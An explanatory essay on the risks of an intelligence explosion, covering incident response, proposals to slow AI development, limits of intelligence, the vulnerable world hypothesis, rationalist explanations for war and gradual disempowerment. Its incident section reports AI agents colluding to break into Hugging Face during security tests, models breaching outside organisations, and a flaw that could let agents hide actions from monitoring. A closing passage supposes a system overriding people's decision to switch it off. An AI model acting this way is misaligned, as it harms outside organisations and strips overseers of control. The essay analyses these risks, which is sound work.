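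On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to keep data private for decades. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group. It is good news that an AI company found the weakness before a criminal did. But if the standards ever need replacing, the work will be much harder than replacing a compression tool, because people will have to change them in a huge number of separate systems.

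Defenders' head start also depends on keeping the best models out of attackers' hands for a while. GovAI cites an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. If an explosion made all AI progress ten times as fast and the gap in ability stayed the same, attackers could download comparable tools after about 12 days. If open models stayed four months behind instead, defenders would keep their head start, but whoever controlled the leading models might become too powerful to restrain. GovAI suggests the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, but this would also shorten the defenders' head start.

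The case for defence is weaker when the AI itself is the danger. Using agents to test the barriers around other agents works only if the testers report what they find. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

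### How quickly people responded in 2026

In July, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. Many of them worked together instead and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August technical report on the incident. That was quick for an investigation of this kind, but it came a week after the attack had ended.

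Outsiders sometimes waited much longer to learn of incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still reviewing its models' activity. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

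Response times may improve, since companies were dealing with a new kind of incident and better monitoring might catch an attack while it is still going on. But these cases include only the incidents that somebody noticed. During an intelligence explosion, a company might replace a model several times before outsiders heard what the original had done.

### Would anyone slow down?

If people can't speed up the remedies enough, they could try to slow down the dangers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. They did not yet call for a slowdown. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

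GovAI goes further and suggests a "speed limit on capabilities growth". It also wants governments to be able to pause particular AI research in data centres and check that rivals are keeping to any agreement. It warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write the paper, but Stan (2026) notes in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion* that they did so in a personal capacity, so their employers haven't committed to any of its proposals.

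The companies' leaders had already begun to say similar things. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), published a few days later, lists obstacles to a slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Cunningham and colleagues think that politics and regulation could substantially slow the deployment of AI, even if AI can sustain its own acceleration. But Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after the September appeals there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

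The companies tried again on 30 November. Amodei proposed that Congress require independent audits, give the government power to block training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

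Amodei's waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A company could complete about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. The wait would limit the number of improvements but not their size, so four generations that each doubled an AI's research ability would still multiply it by 16 in a year. GovAI's speed limit would restrict size as well, but enforcing it would require a reliable measure of capability, and models tend to reach the top of existing measures as they improve. A company might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model instead of training a new one, so a law would have to define "new model" carefully.

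Forethought suggests other ways to make the fastest period less chaotic. A country with a comfortable lead would have room to slow down at the most dangerous time, especially if it had credibly promised to share power and benefits with the countries behind it. Companies could also make the explosion start earlier by making more of the possible software improvements now, which would leave fewer for automated researchers to make later. This would spread the change over a longer period but leave less time to prepare before the explosion began.

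David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. Lawmakers could partly address this objection by applying the strictest rules only to the most advanced developers, as GovAI recommends for reporting and audits. But Ya Libnan reports that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and adapt in ways that leave few safeguards.

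The companies have sometimes slowed down without a law requiring it, though not for long. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but released another model in November. Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training stage of its next model by six weeks. Some employees at the two companies want to stop training new models entirely. Pauses of this length can be enough to find and repair flaws in software, as OpenAI's exercise showed, but they are far too short to build a vaccine factory or negotiate most treaties. Even the shortest wait Amodei proposes, 60 days, is longer than either company's pause in training, and he thinks only a law could make every company observe it.

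## Problems that more intelligence may not solve

A slower pace would give remedies more time to arrive, but some problems might remain even if superintelligent systems were well aligned and came early enough to help. A cleverer system may solve a problem that persists only because nobody has been clever enough to solve it. More intelligence may help much less if the necessary facts cannot be obtained, attack is easier than defence, or people want incompatible things.

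### What no solver can know

Ord lists six ceilings at which an intelligence explosion might stop. The last column of the table is about whether a later system could get past each one.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there | Could a later system get past it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and can't predict everything | No |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Yes, but spreading to other stars would take a very long time |
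| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits | Yes, with another type of hardware |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Yes, with another type of algorithm |
| Training data | There is little data on things people can't easily put into words | Yes, by collecting more |
| The starting system | Its own limitations may stop progress early | Yes, if someone starts again from a better one |

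An intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord points out that people often assume it would stop only at those limits, and so imagine the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. But only the limits of intelligence itself would apply to every problem solver. One of them is that no general test for harm can be perfect, which follows from the halting problem.

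Some of these limits also appear in games. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen and both rooks will lose to any competent opponent. In another game, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing the coin will win half the time on average, however intelligent the opponent is. Ord expects some predictions to be intractable in "agentic domains", which involve predicting what other agents will do.

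He expects the same of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the errors double every two days. Measuring the starting state a million times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 40 days, because the error would return to its old size after about 20 doublings. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. For example, a forecaster who had located a cloud to within a metre would have to locate it to within far less than the width of an atomic nucleus.

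However, people often need to steer a system rather than forecast it. Suppose a controller measures the same system every day to within one unit and pushes it back to where it should be. The remaining error grows to at most about 1.4 units before the next day's correction. If the pushes are accurate, the controller can keep the system on course for a century without being able to forecast two months ahead how the system would behave if left alone. Similarly, cyclists can stay upright for hours without knowing how they will wobble in the next minute.

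Steering requires frequent measurements and enough power to push in the right places. Nobody has that much power over the atmosphere. Steering human affairs means influencing people. A system could make elections predictable by manipulating voters, but most people would consider that worse than not knowing the result. Often the best alternative is to prepare for several outcomes, as a town does when it builds a sea wall without knowing when the next storm will come.

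### When attack is easier than defence

Preparation works less well against a technology that makes destruction easy and protection difficult. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

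Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments might have tried to suppress the discovery, but other physicists would have repeated it, and even a ban on glass would have left pieces of it everywhere. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance.

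The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and almost universally condemned.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their security is at stake.
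3. People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

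Better education or mental health care might reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but probably not by enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that number would prevent a disaster only if the full number were enough to cause one and half were not. Since nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, he estimates that halving the number would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%.

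In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that alignment doesn't remove the danger, because a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. A well-aligned system might refuse to design a virus for a terrorist, but armies and some open-source developers will want systems with fewer restrictions. People can also remove restrictions. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

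Nielsen concludes that safety depends on a system's environment as well as the system, just as safer matches wouldn't be enough to prevent fires. He also thinks alignment research has made things worse by making AI more attractive to customers, which speeds up the race to superintelligence. That criticism is about how people prepare for superintelligence, and little follows from it about what an aligned superintelligence could do once it existed.

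A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *ASI existential risk* makes the best case for an aligned superintelligence, arguing that the defences Nielsen prefers would give only temporary protection, while such a system could do better than human institutions and provide a stable solution. It might also recognise a black ball before anyone draws it. Human scientists have done this at least once. Some of those working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones, realised that immune systems might not recognise them, and publicly abandoned the work.

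Nobody knows whether a cheap technology that could end humanity is possible. Nielsen thinks it probably is, but an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and neither can prove their view. A superintelligent system could investigate, but its research might produce the technology.

### The price of protection

If such a technology existed and no physical defence worked against it, somebody would have to stop every person who tried to use it. Bostrom describes one possible system, in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI would interpret the recordings in real time. If the AI detected suspicious activity, it would alert an official, who could question the wearer or send the police.

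The financial cost would be low. Bostrom suggests that at $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1% of world output. By comparison, Nielsen cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9% of its output in 2014, including $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses.

Mistakes could do more harm. If one person in a million is planning mass destruction and an AI system searching for them wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand, it will accuse about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Better AI would help a lot. If it wrongly accused only one innocent person in a million, there would be about one innocent suspect for every plotter.

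More accurate monitoring doesn't make abuse less likely, though. Bostrom accepts that the system could protect dictators from rebellion, help a majority impose its views on everyone else, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A superintelligent monitor might show officials only genuine plots, but people would then have to trust the monitor and whoever could change its instructions. A government would also have to build the system before it was needed, and Bostrom admits that merely having it on standby could make oppression more likely.

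The monitoring might have to cover every country, since a single release of a bad enough pathogen could kill billions. If one country refused because it valued privacy, the others would have to accept the risk or force it to comply. And monitoring individuals does little to stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom gives the example of a weapon that lets whichever side strikes first destroy the other at little risk to itself, which gives even a fairly peaceful government a reason to attack.

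### Why would rational rivals fight?

Aligned systems wouldn't necessarily prevent a war, because each might serve a different government. Intelligent rivals might still avoid fighting, since war destroys things they could have divided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to war.

Suppose country A has a 70% chance of winning a war against country B, and the war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10% of what they are fighting over. Fighting is then worth 60% of the prize to A and 20% to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 60% and 80% is better for both than fighting.

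Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might fail to agree on such a division. One is *private information*. Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate or hide them. For example, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army before the war of 1904–05. A historian quoted by Fearon suggests this may have been partly because the Japanese army kept its abilities secret. Japan could have claimed to be strong, but a weak country would have made the same claim.

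Better AI could solve much of this problem. It could estimate an army's strength from satellite images and other evidence more accurately than human analysts do. Two governments might also let a system they both trusted inspect their secrets and announce only each side's chance of winning. But each government would have a reason to give the system false data, and its own AI could help produce it. The method would work only if the shared system was better at detecting false data than the governments' AIs were at producing it.

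The other explanation is a *commitment problem*, where both sides would prefer a deal but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Fearon argues that this is why rational states fight preventive wars. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but B will have an overwhelming advantage next year. War would again cost each side 10% of the prize, so fighting now is worth 40% to A. Both would do better by sharing everything equally forever. But next year A would be too weak to punish B for breaking such an agreement, so B could take everything. If this year makes up 5% of the prize's total value, A would get only 5% by keeping the peace, even if B gave it everything this year. A therefore attacks, although both sides understand the situation perfectly.

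A race to superintelligence could easily create a situation like this. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms contribute to a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence, and that commitment problems matter more.

Fearon also considers disputes over things that rivals can't divide, such as a throne. He finds this a weaker explanation for war because the loser can usually get something else in return. Powell (2006) argues that these are really commitment problems. Two countries could draw lots instead of fighting, with odds that match their relative strength, but the loser might then refuse to accept the result.

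More intelligence alone doesn't solve a commitment problem between two countries, because one of them would still gain by breaking its promise. A solution has to change what that country can do or what it would gain. AI might help by making secret violations easier to detect. The two countries could also build a system together and give it the power to enforce their agreement, which would in effect make it a government over both of them. Both would have to trust that system and its successors, and the country that expected to win would have to give up its advantage before it won.

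The Cold War suggests that understanding a danger isn't enough to remove it. Bostrom notes that both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a threat and could have greatly reduced the risk by giving up most of their weapons, which would also have saved them trillions of dollars. After decades of effort, they had disarmed only partly.

Fearon leaves aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thinks the second group is very important in practice. Good advice could help an irrational leader, but a leader who benefits from a war may use good advice to win it rather than avoid it.

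### Which solution?

People can disagree about what to do even when no one is threatening anyone. Nielsen argues that understanding reality is a fairly clear goal for an AI system, while restrictions on its behaviour depend on values that people struggle to agree on. Someone has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and an army and a medical charity may decide differently.

A superintelligent system could resolve many disagreements by establishing the facts behind them. Two people who disagree about a new drug because they expect different side effects may agree once they know what the side effects are. The system might also find a compromise that nobody had thought of, or make society so rich that some disputes no longer mattered. But it couldn't resolve every dispute in these ways, because people who knew exactly what would happen could still disagree about how much animals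 matter, or how much the present generation should give up for future ones.

Voting doesn't always produce an answer either. Suppose three equally large groups have to choose what to do with the wealth that AI creates.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share it out now | Fund public services | Save it for later generations |
| 2 | Fund public services | Save it for later generations | Share it out now |
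| 3 | Save it for later generations | Share it out now | Fund public services |

Suppose an AI system must decide whether to share out a sum of money among three groups, spend it on services, or save it. Two of the groups prefer sharing it out over funding services, two prefer funding services over saving it, and two prefer saving it over sharing it out. Whatever the system chooses, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. A more intelligent system can't find an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, because there isn't one.

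A superintelligent system could still choose a fair procedure, divide the money between the three uses, or let each group spend its own share as it likes. Human governments already handle disagreement in these ways, and it would probably do so better. But people disagree about which procedures are fair, and groups can't always act independently. For example, if one group wants to ban a dangerous kind of research that another wants to do, the ban protects the first group only if it applies to both.

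### Would people still be in control?

People could also agree on everything they wanted and still lose the power to insist on it, because institutions no longer needed them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this *gradual disempowerment* in a 2025 paper of that name. Each step can look sensible. A ministry that lets AI make its decisions may answer letters faster. A company that does the same may serve its customers better, and a competitor that insists on human decisions falls behind.

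Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster, and people might still be alive and rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining that influence. Delegating decisions isn't enough to cause it, because people may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

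An aligned system might try to fix this problem. It could guarantee everyone an income, give citizens a veto over important decisions, and explain those decisions clearly enough for them to use the veto. Whether these measures would give people back control depends partly on what the system would do if they made a choice it thought was bad. If it would override their decision to switch it off, even out of concern for them, the system would still be in control.

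People have more control over a superintelligent system if it would let them switch it off, but perhaps less than it seems. They may no longer know how to run hospitals or power stations without it, so switching it off could be a disaster. They may also understand so little of what it does that they approve whatever it recommends. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice is still in control if he can refuse the operation and ask someone else, but he has much less control if the only other surgeon is a copy of the first.

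Rulers who needed people's work had a reason to respect their rights even without goodwill. Rights guaranteed by a superintelligent system would depend almost entirely on its goals and those of its successors. Some people would accept this dependence if the results were good enough, and others would not. More intelligence couldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

The system could make people less dependent on it by teaching them to run essential services and leaving some important decisions entirely to them. But people would then have to keep doing work that machines could do better, and they would sometimes make worse decisions than the system would.
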